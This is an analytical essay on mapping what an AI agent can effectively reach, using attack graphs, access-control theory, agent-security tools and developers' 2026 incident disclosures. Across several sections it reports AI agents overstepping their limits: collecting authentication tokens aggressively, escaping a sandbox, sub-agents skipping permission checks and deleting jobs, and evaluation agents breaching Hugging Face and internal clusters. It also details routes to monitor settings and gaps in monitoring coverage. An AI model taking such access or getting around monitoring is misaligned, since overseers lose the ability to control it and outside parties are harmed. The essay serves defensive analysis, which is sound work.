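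Suppose the laboratory has found the key to the upload account U on workstation H and revoked it. H now holds a different credential, token K, which can change the monitor settings M, but only if a reviewer approves. The nightly pipeline and the ticket bot B work as before. A defender collects eight records:

| Record | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A may write to E | A | Writing to E |
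| A may work on H | A | Use of H |
| A may send requests to B | A | Requests to B |
| R runs the code in E every night without review | Writing to E | Running code as R |
| R may read W | Running code as R | Reading W |
| H holds token K | Use of H | K |
| K may change M if a reviewer approves | K and an approval | Changing M |
| B changes M on request | Requests to B | Changing M |

The first three records are A's nominal list, and the program knows nothing else about A. It then adds nodes in rounds:

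| Round | Added in this round | Reach at the end of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | A |
| 1 | E, H, B | A, E, H, B |
| 2 | R through E, K through H, changing M through B | A, E, H, B, R, K, changing M |
| 3 | Reading W through R | A, E, H, B, R, K, changing M, reading W |
| 4 | Nothing | No change |

A can therefore read W through three edges (A to E, E to R, R to W) and write to M through two (A to B, B to M). Neither asset is on A's nominal list. The computed reach doesn't include writing to W, because R can only read the store and U's key is no longer on H. If the key had still been there, the second round would have added U and the third would have added write access to W.

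The route through K stays blocked. K enters the reach in the second round and lowers its rule's counter from two to one, but the counter never reaches zero because nothing in the set can supply a reviewer's approval. M is still in the reach because of B. A team that examined only K would have found the approval condition, confirmed that it worked and wrongly concluded that A couldn't change the monitor settings.

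If the laboratory changed B so that it refused A's requests to alter M, only the approval condition would protect M from A, so it would matter who can approve changes. Suppose that, to save its engineers time, the laboratory let a second agent, D, approve changes to monitoring. Neither agent could change M alone, because A has a token but no approval and D has no token. A computation that starts from both A and D would show M within reach again, but separate reports on the two agents would show no problem.

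### BloodHound's extension for Microsoft agents

MulVAL's rules and BloodHound's edges originally covered people and ordinary programs, but developers have begun adding AI agents to both. *ATAG* (2025) extends MulVAL with rules for applications built from agents. BloodHound's addition covers agents that companies build with Microsoft's products.

Microsoft Entra is a cloud service for managing accounts, and its Agent ID feature gives AI agents their own identities. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) explains that these build on the type of identity Entra already provides for programs, but add new objects and relationships. On 28 July 2026, SpecterOps (2026) announced support for Agent ID in BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial version of BloodHound. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026), posted the same day, describes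 the extension as "currently in preview".

*Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) is the vendor's own account of how the extension works, written by its vice president of research and development. The extension addresses a version of the confused deputy problem, in which an agent acts under a different identity from the person using it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an agent's maker can supply their own credentials for it to use with other services. Anyone allowed to use the agent can then trigger actions that run with the maker's access.

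BloodHound represents this with the edge AZAgent_ActsAs, which connects the agent to the identity it uses. In Shamir's example, an employee with few rights is allowed to use an agent, the agent acts as its maker, and the maker has access to sensitive resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Each setting looks reasonable separately, because the employee is supposed to use the agent and the maker needs the access for their own work. But together they form a three-edge path from the employee to the resources that doesn't depend on the employee's own Azure permissions.

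The extension adds the "acts as" edge only when it has confirmed that the agent uses credentials other than the caller's. This restriction is sensible because an agent can also work "on behalf of" its caller, using the caller's own rights, and an edge to the maker would then show a path that doesn't exist.

Shamir describes several variations. If the maker lets anyone with the link use the agent, the path starts from an anonymous stranger. A co-author who can edit the agent's instructions has even more influence than a user, because the co-author can change what the agent does with the same credentials. An agent can also start an automated workflow, which may start another with its own saved connections. By that stage, the decision to allow an action may not depend on who the original user was.

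Another of the extension's connections runs from a "blueprint" to the agent identities that belong to it. According to SpecterOps, whoever compromises a blueprint may gain all of those identities. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) similarly found that someone who can add a credential to a blueprint can access every agent identity associated with it, including those in other organisations. One connection into a blueprint can therefore add many accounts to an agent's reach.

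SpecterOps also says that BloodHound Enterprise can now follow a path across several companies' systems in a single graph that covers Amazon's AWS cloud, GitHub, Okta, Jamf, Active Directory and Entra (Help Net Security, *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security*). If this works as described, it would suit paths like A's route to the weights, which might start in a GitHub repository and end in cloud storage. Neither Shamir nor Help Net Security gives test results showing how many real paths the software finds or misses.

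Shamir acknowledges that the Entra extension is also incomplete. It doesn't yet create edges for connections shared between users, for people who can run a workflow but not edit it, or for several relationships in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developing AI applications. He explains that SpecterOps leaves out relationships it can't yet collect reliably instead of guessing them. This keeps false paths out of the graph, but the computed reach may be too small as a result.

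An agent like A, which runs commands on a workstation and has no Copilot Studio settings, would need different edges. BloodHound lets users upload their own nodes and edges, so the laboratory could add the eight records from the example. The laboratory would have to find out for itself that B changes M on request, because that fact is in B's code, not in any identity service.

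## How far can a computed reach be trusted?

The program will find everything agent A can reach through the example laboratory's eight records. But a defender wants to know whether A could ever read the weights or change the monitor settings in the laboratory itself, where people and programs keep adding accounts, files and permissions. Three computer scientists proved in 1976 that no program can answer the most general version of that question.

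### The safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer system as a table with a row for every subject (a user or program that can act) and a column for every object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command may first check that certain rights are present, and then it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give anyone else the right to read it.

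The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can add a given right to a cell that lacked it. If so, the right can leak. In the example laboratory, a defender would ask whether A could ever gain the right to read the checkpoint store W.

Before asking whether A can get access to W, the defender has to delete from the table anyone who could grant that access but whom the company trusts not to. Otherwise the answer is trivially yes, since an administrator can grant it. But deleting the administrator makes sense only if A can't take control of her account, which is itself a question about A's reach.

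Harrison and colleagues prove that no program can answer the safety question for every system. They construct commands that imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can carry out any computation using an endless tape of symbols. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape and owns the subject for the next cell, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is working on that cell, the machine's current state. Each command imitates one move, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. One particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. A program that could answer the safety question for every system could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which no program can do.

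This doesn't prevent a defender from proving that one particular system is safe. Some restricted kinds of system also have a method that always works:

| Kind of system | Can a program always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | No |
| Commands never remove anything | No |
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes |
| Commands never create subjects or objects | Yes, but probably in exponential time |
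| Take-grant model | Yes, in linear time |

The result for systems that never remove anything comes from a 1978 paper by Harrison and Ruzzo, which Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* covers. Limiting each command to a single operation makes safety decidable but isn't realistic, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two. (Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the 1976 proof about how hard this case is.)

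### A derivation in the take-grant model

*Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with the linear-time result, also from 1976. Their take-grant model is a graph in which each edge lists one node's rights over another. A subject with the "take" right over a node can take any right the node holds. A subject with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new nodes and give up rights.

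Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, start with a simple case. One user, Abel, has the take right over another, Baker, who can read a file. Abel takes the right to read the file, which completes the derivation.

A less obvious case, adapted from another of their examples, begins with program X holding the grant right over program Y, which can read W. X can give rights to Y but can't take any, so it seems unable to get Y's access. It can if Y cooperates:

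| Step | Action | New right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X creates a new object, N | X can take from N and grant to N |
| 2 | X grants to Y | Y can grant to N |
| 3 | Y grants to N | N holds the right to read W |
| 4 | X takes from N | X can read W |

X could not have obtained the right without creating N, which wasn't in the original graph. In this model, a program doesn't have to try every possible creation, which would take forever. Every new node is connected to the original graph through a single subject, and Bishop and Snyder's proof lets that subject stand in for the node. Bishop writes in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that neither the direction of a take or grant edge nor its label matters if the two subjects cooperate. The program therefore only needs to look for a suitable chain in the original graph. Since direction doesn't matter when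 subjects cooperate, there is also a good argument for treating a one-way channel between two agents as two-way.

### Getting a copy

The derivation moves a right, but an agent may be able to get the information without that right. Bishop and Snyder call it de jure acquisition when a user uses their own direct authority to read information, and de facto acquisition when they get it without necessarily having that authority, usually with someone's help. In their example, Baker has no right to read Charlie's file, but both can use a shared mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox, and Baker reads the copy without gaining the right to read the file.

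Having a copy of a file differs from having access to it, because the copy may be incomplete and won't include later changes to the original. Neither limitation offers much protection if the file contains a finished model's weights.

The paper gives four rules for finding such transfers of information, each of which adds a dashed edge to the graph to mark a possible flow. Testing for rights and information together also takes linear time. Swapping "read" and "write" in the rules gives a corresponding test for whether someone can pass information into a file they have no right to change. A graph built only from permissions would contain none of the dashed edges, so a defender protecting weights needs to include shared folders, mailboxes and logs in the graph.

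Both tests assume that everyone cooperates perfectly. Bishop and Snyder suggest relaxing this by counting how many "conspirators" a transfer needs, since a large group is harder to recruit. That is reasonable for people but less so for software. For example, the ticket bot B changes the monitor settings whenever a valid ticket arrives, so A doesn't have to recruit it.

### The cost of a fixed graph

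The computation in the example laboratory avoids undecidability because it only adds nodes to the agent's reach, never removing any, and the number of nodes is fixed. Without a fixed number, the program could keep adding new nodes forever.

However, the answer applies only to the nodes and rules in the graph. If the defender's graph contained X, Y and W, but no rule about creating objects, the program would find no path from X to W. The defender could add an edge for the combined effect of the four steps, but would first have to know that those steps were possible.

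A fixed graph can also overstate an agent's reach. Suppose two steps on a path both need the same single-use token. The program would count the path as open, because under the monotonicity assumption a token remains available after use.

Miller's larger sets, TA and BA, also depend on complete data. They can rule access out only if the company knows every permission.

### Missing edges and old data

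Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's predictions with what happened to real machines. Within two days, attackers compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had predicted they could not. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame errors by the vulnerability scanner and the way MulVAL interpreted vulnerability data. They knew of no earlier test of attack graphs under realistic conditions, though researchers had been proposing such graphs since at least 1998.

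The 29% figure comes from one test of one tool and isn't an estimate for a graph of accounts, keys and pipelines. But it shows that a correct search can give badly wrong answers if the data are poor. The same could happen if a company's secret scanner missed the key on workstation H.

Other edges are missing because nobody thought to look for that kind of connection. Anthropic knew that Claude Cowork could contact its API but hadn't considered that this would let the agent upload files to a stranger's account. The OpenAI agents that disabled their own monitoring also seem to have used an edge that nobody had drawn.

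Even a complete graph goes out of date. After somebody revokes a key, the graph still shows a path that no longer exists, and it misses any path opened by a newly saved key. A daily scan limits both errors for the company's own files and accounts, but it may not help with outside services. Anthropic points out that a company can inspect a tool installed on its own machines and keep it at a fixed version, whereas a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after approval. Such a change can alter the edges leading out of the tool without altering the agent's edge to it.

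Software flaws that nobody has discovered yet can't be in the graph either. Ou and colleagues partly address this by assuming that any two programs have unknown flaws, which reveals the resources that depend on a single piece of software being sound. But the result depends on how many flaws the defender assumes. If every program might be flawed, nearly everything is within reach and the graph no longer helps the defender decide what to fix.

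### Edges that an agent creates

An agent can add connections during ordinary work. It may schedule a job, start a server, create an account or save a file that another program later runs. Each of these can invalidate a graph that was correct when the agent started.

Text can create such connections too. Anthropic warns that agents increasingly keep information between sessions, in saved memories, instruction files, shared workspaces and the folders that long-running agents use. If hostile instructions get into one of these places, the agent loads them every time it starts.

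Suppose one agent can browse the web but can't reach the weights, another can read the weights but never browses, and both use the same notes file. The first agent saves text from a website to the file, and the second reads it in a later session. A graph of either session alone would contain no path from the website to the weights. The defender can find the path by giving the notes file its own node, with an edge from every agent that can write to it and an edge to every agent that reads it.

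A defender can handle many of these cases by adding rules for what an agent can create. If A may schedule jobs, the graph needs an edge from A to every account under which those jobs could run, even if A has never scheduled one. The added edges make the computed reach larger, and some of them will never matter.

### Approvals that stop less than expected

In the example laboratory, the program treats the path through token K as closed because A can't supply a reviewer's approval. This is correct only if the reviewer refuses the requests they should refuse.

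The 93% approval rate comes from Anthropic's own usage data for Claude Code. Anthropic attributes it to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The rate is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show which requests users refuse. If ten out of 1,000 requests were harmful, the 70 refusals might include all ten or none. A defender needs to know how often people approve harmful requests, which Anthropic could measure by mixing in test requests that a careful reviewer ought to refuse but that do no harm if approved.

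Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They may have become careless, or found a better way to supervise it. Interrupting works well when an agent gradually strays from its task, but less well against a single command that changes a monitor's settings, which could finish before anyone notices.

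Letting a program make some of the decisions avoids fatigue, but the program also makes mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's "auto mode", which automates the safer approvals, stops about 83% of overeager actions before they happen, so about 17% get through.

An approval step can also come too late. Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a folder before it starts work. But between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that could run before the user had agreed. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the folder's settings at startup, and those settings could contain a command that ran immediately. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs the folder's settings. Before the fix, a graph based on the product's design would have included an approval condition that the software didn't enforce.

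### Adding likelihoods

Some paths exist but are hard to use. A job may run only once a month, or a key may work only while a certain machine is switched on. The probabilities that Phillips and Swiler attached to edges help distinguish such paths from easy ones.

Suppose that the three steps on a path succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If the steps are independent, the probability that one attempt succeeds is

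0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

If the attempts are independent too, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.36)⁵ ≈ 0.89

A single attempt on this path succeeds with probability 0.36, but an agent that can try five times will probably succeed at least once. A reviewer who sees only the single-attempt figure could badly underestimate the risk.

Both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful. Without that assumption, the three probabilities imply only that a single attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. It is 0.5 if the first two steps work whenever the third does, and 0.2 if no two steps fail on the same attempt. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, but a company is more likely to have estimated each step separately.

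The five attempts may not be independent, so the true probability can be lower or higher than 0.89. If the first attempt fails because a key has expired, the other four will fail too, and the probability stays at 0.36. But an agent that learns from failure may do better than 0.89, because it can read an error message, correct its request and continue from the last step that worked. Even without learning, an agent that keeps what it gained at each step and can try every step five times has a probability of about 0.97 of finishing, if the tries are independent. If it does learn, the 0.5 for the last step applies only to the first try and may rise after that.

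Anthropic's test results show that a failure can be very rare in a single test and still be fairly likely over a long period of use. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and the rate rose to about 5–6% when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. These rounded figures can't show whether adapting helped, because the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be nearly 10% if the true single-attempt rate were exactly 0.1%, but about 5% if it were 0.05%.

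Likelihood estimates help decide which paths to close first. Using them to delete unlikely edges from the graph is riskier, because an estimate may be wrong and deleting an edge hides every path that uses it. The estimates also mix whether a path would work with whether the agent would try it.

### AgentSecGraph

Two recent tools build graphs from the source code of agent software. These graphs could supply some of the edges that permission records lack, and the tools' test results give an idea of how reliable those edges are.

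*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, which examines code without running it. It starts from operations that could affect security, such as running a command, writing a file or using a credential. It then traces backwards through the code to check whether something the agent supplies might influence each operation. It also looks for guards, such as a list of permitted commands. If the code replaces the value the agent supplied with a fixed one before the operation runs, AgentSecGraph drops that connection.

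Cui ran the tool on 67 public repositories of agent software containing 37,542 source files. It found 23,866 candidate operations in 51 minutes on a laptop. For 41% of them it found evidence that an input could influence the operation, and for 13% it found a possible guard. These figures count what the tool detected, so they don't measure how much of the software is dangerous. The rates also vary widely by type of operation, from 84% of file writes to 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser actions. Cui doesn't establish how much of this variation comes from the software and how much from connections the tool missed.

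To test the candidates in practice, Cui reproduced 22 behaviours from 13 repositories. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 worked as the code suggested, but didn't count as vulnerabilities under the conditions tested because of protections or limits on their use. The 22 cases weren't a random sample, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

Cui reports neither precision (the share of findings that are correct) nor recall (the share of real cases that the tool finds). The study lists 344 operations that could have served as a test set, but independent reviewers hadn't finished labelling them. The study's most impressive figure, 91.1%, is the share of relevant facts that the graph kept, or 41 of the 45 that Cui listed for nine cases from two repositories. A simpler version that recorded only the operation kept nine, but it was bound to do worse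 because it discards most of the facts by design.

For all four facts that the full graph lost, someone had confirmed that there was no guard, but the graph had no way to record this. A company's graph should distinguish protection that is confirmed missing from protection that nobody has checked for, because the first needs fixing and the second investigating.

### AgentLens

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by testing the paths it finds. The tool builds a graph of an agent's components, with edges for calls between them and for the flow of data and control. It uses public vulnerability databases and a language model that searches the code to mark known types of weakness, and it records any guardrails. It then searches for paths from places where outside text can enter to operations that could do damage. For each path, a language model writes a realistic task of up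 to five turns, and AgentLens runs the agent on it to see whether a security violation occurs. Experts review the results.

The researchers used AgentLens to test five widely used open-source coding agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code), which took about 40 minutes per agent. Of 70 candidate paths, 44 (62.86%) led to confirmed vulnerabilities. Twelve of these vulnerabilities now have entries in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. The 26 unconfirmed paths aren't necessarily false, since a test can fail even if the path works.

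Counting weaknesses would have been a poor substitute for tracing paths. Goose had 303 components with a possible weakness, about five times as many as Aider, but it had only 12 paths, while Aider had 19.

One of the confirmed flaws was in an approval step. Aider asks its user to confirm before it fetches a web address, but neither the prompt nor the code behind it checked whether the address was internal. The user could approve what looked like a request for documentation while Aider contacted a service that should have been off limits. A graph would correctly include an approval condition here, but meeting that condition didn't ensure that the address was external.

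No complete list of the five agents' flaws exists, so Lv and colleagues couldn't calculate how many AgentLens missed. Instead, they made a separate test set from 20 publicly known vulnerabilities in another agent, OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15 and raised no false alarms. Used alone, Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind AgentLens, found none in one attempt and two in each of two others. The model may have seen reports of some of these flaws during training, which would make the 75% detection rate too optimistic for new ones. But its poor results on its own suggest that memory doesn't explain much of the score.

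| | AgentSecGraph | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 67 repositories | Five coding agents |
| Result | 23,866 candidate operations | 70 candidate paths, 44 confirmed vulnerabilities |
| Missed cases | Not measured | 5 of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw |
| False alarms | Not measured | None in the OpenClaw test |

Lv and colleagues also compared AgentLens with two earlier tools. On Langflow, an application for building AI software, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz three and Agent Audit none. On Aider, AgentLens confirmed eight, AgentFuzz none and Agent Audit three. Agent Audit, which doesn't run the software, raised alarms about dummy keys in test files. AgentFuzz found 171 chains of calls in Aider that led to sensitive operations, but none of its 30 test messages reached one. The comparison comes from AgentLens's own developers, but defenders should expect both kinds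 of failure. A scanner can draw an edge from a key that doesn't open anything, and a failed test doesn't prove that a path is closed.

### From one program to a company

Neither tool traces access beyond a single application. AgentSecGraph can sometimes establish that an agent's input influences a command, but in all 23,866 cases it recovered nothing about the privileges the operation would run with. Those privileges are crucial for a company to know, because A's test code reaches the weights only through the runner's account. A company would have to join the code graph to its records of accounts, pipelines and credentials, and a mistake in any of these joins could hide a path.

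Small error rates also add up over a long path. If a company's tools found each edge with a probability of 75%, independently of the others, they would find all three edges of A's route to the weights only about 42% of the time. The 75% here is only an illustration, since AgentLens's 75% was for whole vulnerabilities in one program, not single edges. False edges make the computed reach too large. One false edge into a powerful account adds everything that account can reach, and engineers who keep investigating paths that don't exist may stop taking the graph seriously.

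A path in the graph is therefore worth checking, and reading a workflow file or testing a harmless request can usually settle whether it is real. The absence of a path is much weaker evidence. To find out how weak, a company could copy the OpenClaw test by listing the paths its staff and past incidents have already revealed, then counting how many appear in a graph built without that knowledge.

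## What have AI developers disclosed about their own agents' reach?

Since February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed several incidents in which an agent got somewhere unexpected, along with some general statements about how much access their agents have. A company that wants to test its graph against known paths can start with these incidents.

### Routine access to internal services

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic reasons that the risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents become more capable and gain more access. The company thinks the benefits justify the access, as long as it can cap the damage.

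Anthropic chose to grant this access, so the agents' full reach is at least as large. Permission to stop a service is also different from permission to read or change what it holds. For example, an agent that could take down the service that collects agents' logs could interrupt monitoring, even without permission to edit any monitoring settings. Anthropic doesn't name the services it has in mind.

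Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes staff using Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, for research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, both with and without a human operator. This work puts agents close to model weights and monitoring, though an agent can work on a system without having permission to change it.

### Agents that collect tokens

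Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, also from February 2026, lists "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" among the behaviours the company saw when staff tried out Opus 4.6 internally. The agents seem to have acted on their own initiative, since Anthropic groups the behaviour with risky actions that the model took without asking permission. In Anthropic's phishing exercise that month, by contrast, the prompt specified which credentials Claude should read.

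The one-line description leaves out whose tokens the agents collected, what the tokens gave access to and how often this happened, so nobody outside the company can compare what the agents were meant to access with what they reached. Anthropic noticed the behaviour by monitoring the trial. It then changed Claude Code to make the model less overeager, and found that prompting partly fixed the problem in coding tasks but didn't help when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

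Anthropic argues that the model was only trying to complete its assigned tasks and that such overeagerness is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic may be right about the model's motives, but the remedy affects only what the model tends to do. The tokens may still be readable, and the next model may be less restrained.

Other Claude models have also worked around restrictions to finish a task. Anthropic mentions one that escaped a sandbox to do so. The company expects more capable models to make fewer mistakes but to be better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid.

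### Unmonitored agents on a sensitive cluster

The most informative case about internal access is in section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to a security blogger's reading of the report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's logging and automated monitoring didn't cover this employee's AI use.

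Old instructions caused the main agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. Monitoring didn't cover the sub-agents either. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record of what happened.

The old instructions removed the permission checks, which were an approval condition, for every sub-agent. A graph with a single node for "the agent" could therefore have shown the path to other people's jobs as needing approval. To show the path correctly, a defender would need a separate node for the sub-agents, with an edge from the main agent and no approval condition on the sub-agents' actions.

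Job owners are likely to notice when their jobs are deleted. If a sub-agent had only read a sensitive file, it might have left no visible sign and no log to check later. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often unmonitored agents on such clusters read things they shouldn't.

Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi quotes the company's admission that its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of these clusters. Neither commentary identifies the sensitive resources, so it is unclear whether the sub-agents could reach any weights.

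### Access to weights

In its February sabotage report, Anthropic writes that it protects direct access to weights against some forms of insider risk. It also does not expect to give Opus 4.6 higher permissions than a single insider has, unless it adds further safeguards. These statements concern permissions and direct access, so they don't rule out an indirect path through a pipeline.

ai.rud.is lists ten controls on weights from the August report. Some of them would help to close the kinds of path in the example laboratory, depending on how Anthropic applies them:

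| Control | What it could prevent | What it might leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve access to weights | One person, or an agent using their login, opening the weights alone | Automated jobs, if their accounts are exempt |
| Privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour | Long use of a forgotten login session | Use within the hour |
| Limits on outgoing data | Quickly copying a large model out of the company | Changing weights where they are stored |
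| Separated networks | Direct connections from an agent's machine to the store | Requests through a service that both networks can reach |

The two-person rule would help most against agent A's route through the nightly pipeline, but a laboratory that tests its models every night has an obvious reason to exempt the pipeline's account. The other controls include hardware security keys and a list of approved programs. Anthropic published caveats on some of the ten controls but redacted the caveats on six, and did not say which six.

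Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown exploits, and says no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of stopping them. Excluding insiders matters for agents because an agent running under an employee's account starts with an insider's access.

### Gaps in monitoring

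In February, Anthropic's automatic monitor checked at least 10% of most users' Claude Code prompts. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't tested its monitors from end to end and that they didn't cover every internal use of its models. It also required a person to review code before it entered a shared codebase, but this adds an approval step only to paths that begin with merged code.

The company rated monitoring and related safeguards as moderate protection against a model copying itself out of the company, but weak protection against a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running inside the company without being under the company's control.

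In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, it corrected the document to clarify that its red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered one key component of the monitoring system rather than all of it.

By August, Anthropic had two offline monitors for internal traffic. One read only the model's output, and the other also read the prompt. ai.rud.is gives their coverage:

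| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | Output | All |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

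About half of the text from agent software passed through the second monitor at some point. After another stage filtered out false alarms, researchers reviewed about 50 sessions a week by hand.

A low sampling rate can still catch a long episode. If the monitor samples requests independently at 0.2%, the probability that it checks at least one of n requests is

1 − 0.998ⁿ

The probability that the monitor checks at least one request is about 18% for 100 requests and 63% for 500. But if the harmful part is a single request that changes a monitor's settings, the probability that the monitor checks that request is 0.2%, and it still has to recognise the problem.

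The August report also acknowledges simple ways to disable the monitoring. Anthropic omitted the details from the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data. An employee of METR, an independent research organisation, spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

The August report also describes a gap that involved people rather than agents. From May 2025 to April 2026, all traffic from the vendors that supply Anthropic with human feedback ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The gap affected about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. The flag that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of anything they would have caught, so there were no alerts to show that the protection was missing. A monitor's settings therefore deserve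 protection, because an agent that could change such a flag could turn off a safeguard and remove much of the evidence that it was off.

According to thezvi, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI analyse them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people or models. Anthropic calls this goal "eyes on everything" and aims to reach it by the time its models can largely automate AI research. Such logs could reveal paths that agents have already used, but not untried ones.

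### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

OpenAI had intended some of its evaluation agents to work in isolated environments without direct internet access. The agents could install software through an internal service that many other workloads also used. In its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI described this environment as "highly isolated".

In July 2026, the agents reached the internet through this shared infrastructure and broke into parts of the production systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that they also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. The agents were trying to solve their evaluation tasks, and nobody had told them to attack these systems.

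The agents gained administrator rights over a cluster inside OpenAI, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. They also obtained tokens for services that managed secrets, cloud identities and a CI platform. Each of these can lead directly to many other accounts or systems. A token for a secrets service, for instance, may give access to other accounts' credentials, depending on the token's permissions.

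A graph could have shown part of this in advance. The agents left messages for one another on the shared service, which at first required no software flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for it. The service would be a node in the graph, like the shared notes file in the earlier example. Other steps used previously unknown flaws, so permission records alone would not have revealed those steps. A defender could still have asked what the agents would reach if the shared service were compromised, much as Ou and colleagues did for programs with unknown flaws.

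OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an evaluation but advised that they didn't need to stop it. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the shared service unavailable. Staff found that someone had gained administrator access, and took the service offline. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed. |
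| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate and find the connection. |

The monitoring tool raised its first alert about unusual activity two weeks before the Hugging Face compromise, but the staff who responded didn't recognise how serious it was. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

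The company made some changes immediately. After the July outage, it removed the shared credential from new research workloads. Once it understood the full incident, it removed the shared service from that research environment and initially blocked all outgoing network access. It also moved the affected models' weights into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that parts of training stopped for two weeks and that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August.

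OpenAI's longer-term plan comes closer to restricting effective access than most of the controls described so far. It bars high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, meaning access either directly or through any other service. The one exception is a controlled service that supplies cached pages for specific tasks. OpenAI is also running high-risk code in virtual machines, adding two independent layers of network controls, and isolating, restricting or replacing the services that this code can still reach. Technical controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundaries.

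A company can enforce a rule against transitive access only on the indirect routes it knows about. OpenAI plans to use its own models to search for vulnerabilities and test the boundaries regularly, which could reveal some routes missing from its records.

OpenAI also found a gap in its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. It has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluations of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is the company's own retrospective estimate, and the earlier alerts hadn't been enough.

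### Later disclosures

OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluations, which led to disclosures in July, September and October. They concern outside systems rather than weights or internal monitoring:

| Disclosed in 2026 | Intended access | What the agents reached | How Anthropic noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Test systems, without the open internet | Systems belonging to three companies | Its review of 141,006 test sessions |
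| September | A test environment | Other external systems | Sessions that its first review had missed |
| October | Websites needed for assigned tasks | Federal, state and local government websites, where some attempts went beyond the task | Its review of evaluation transcripts |

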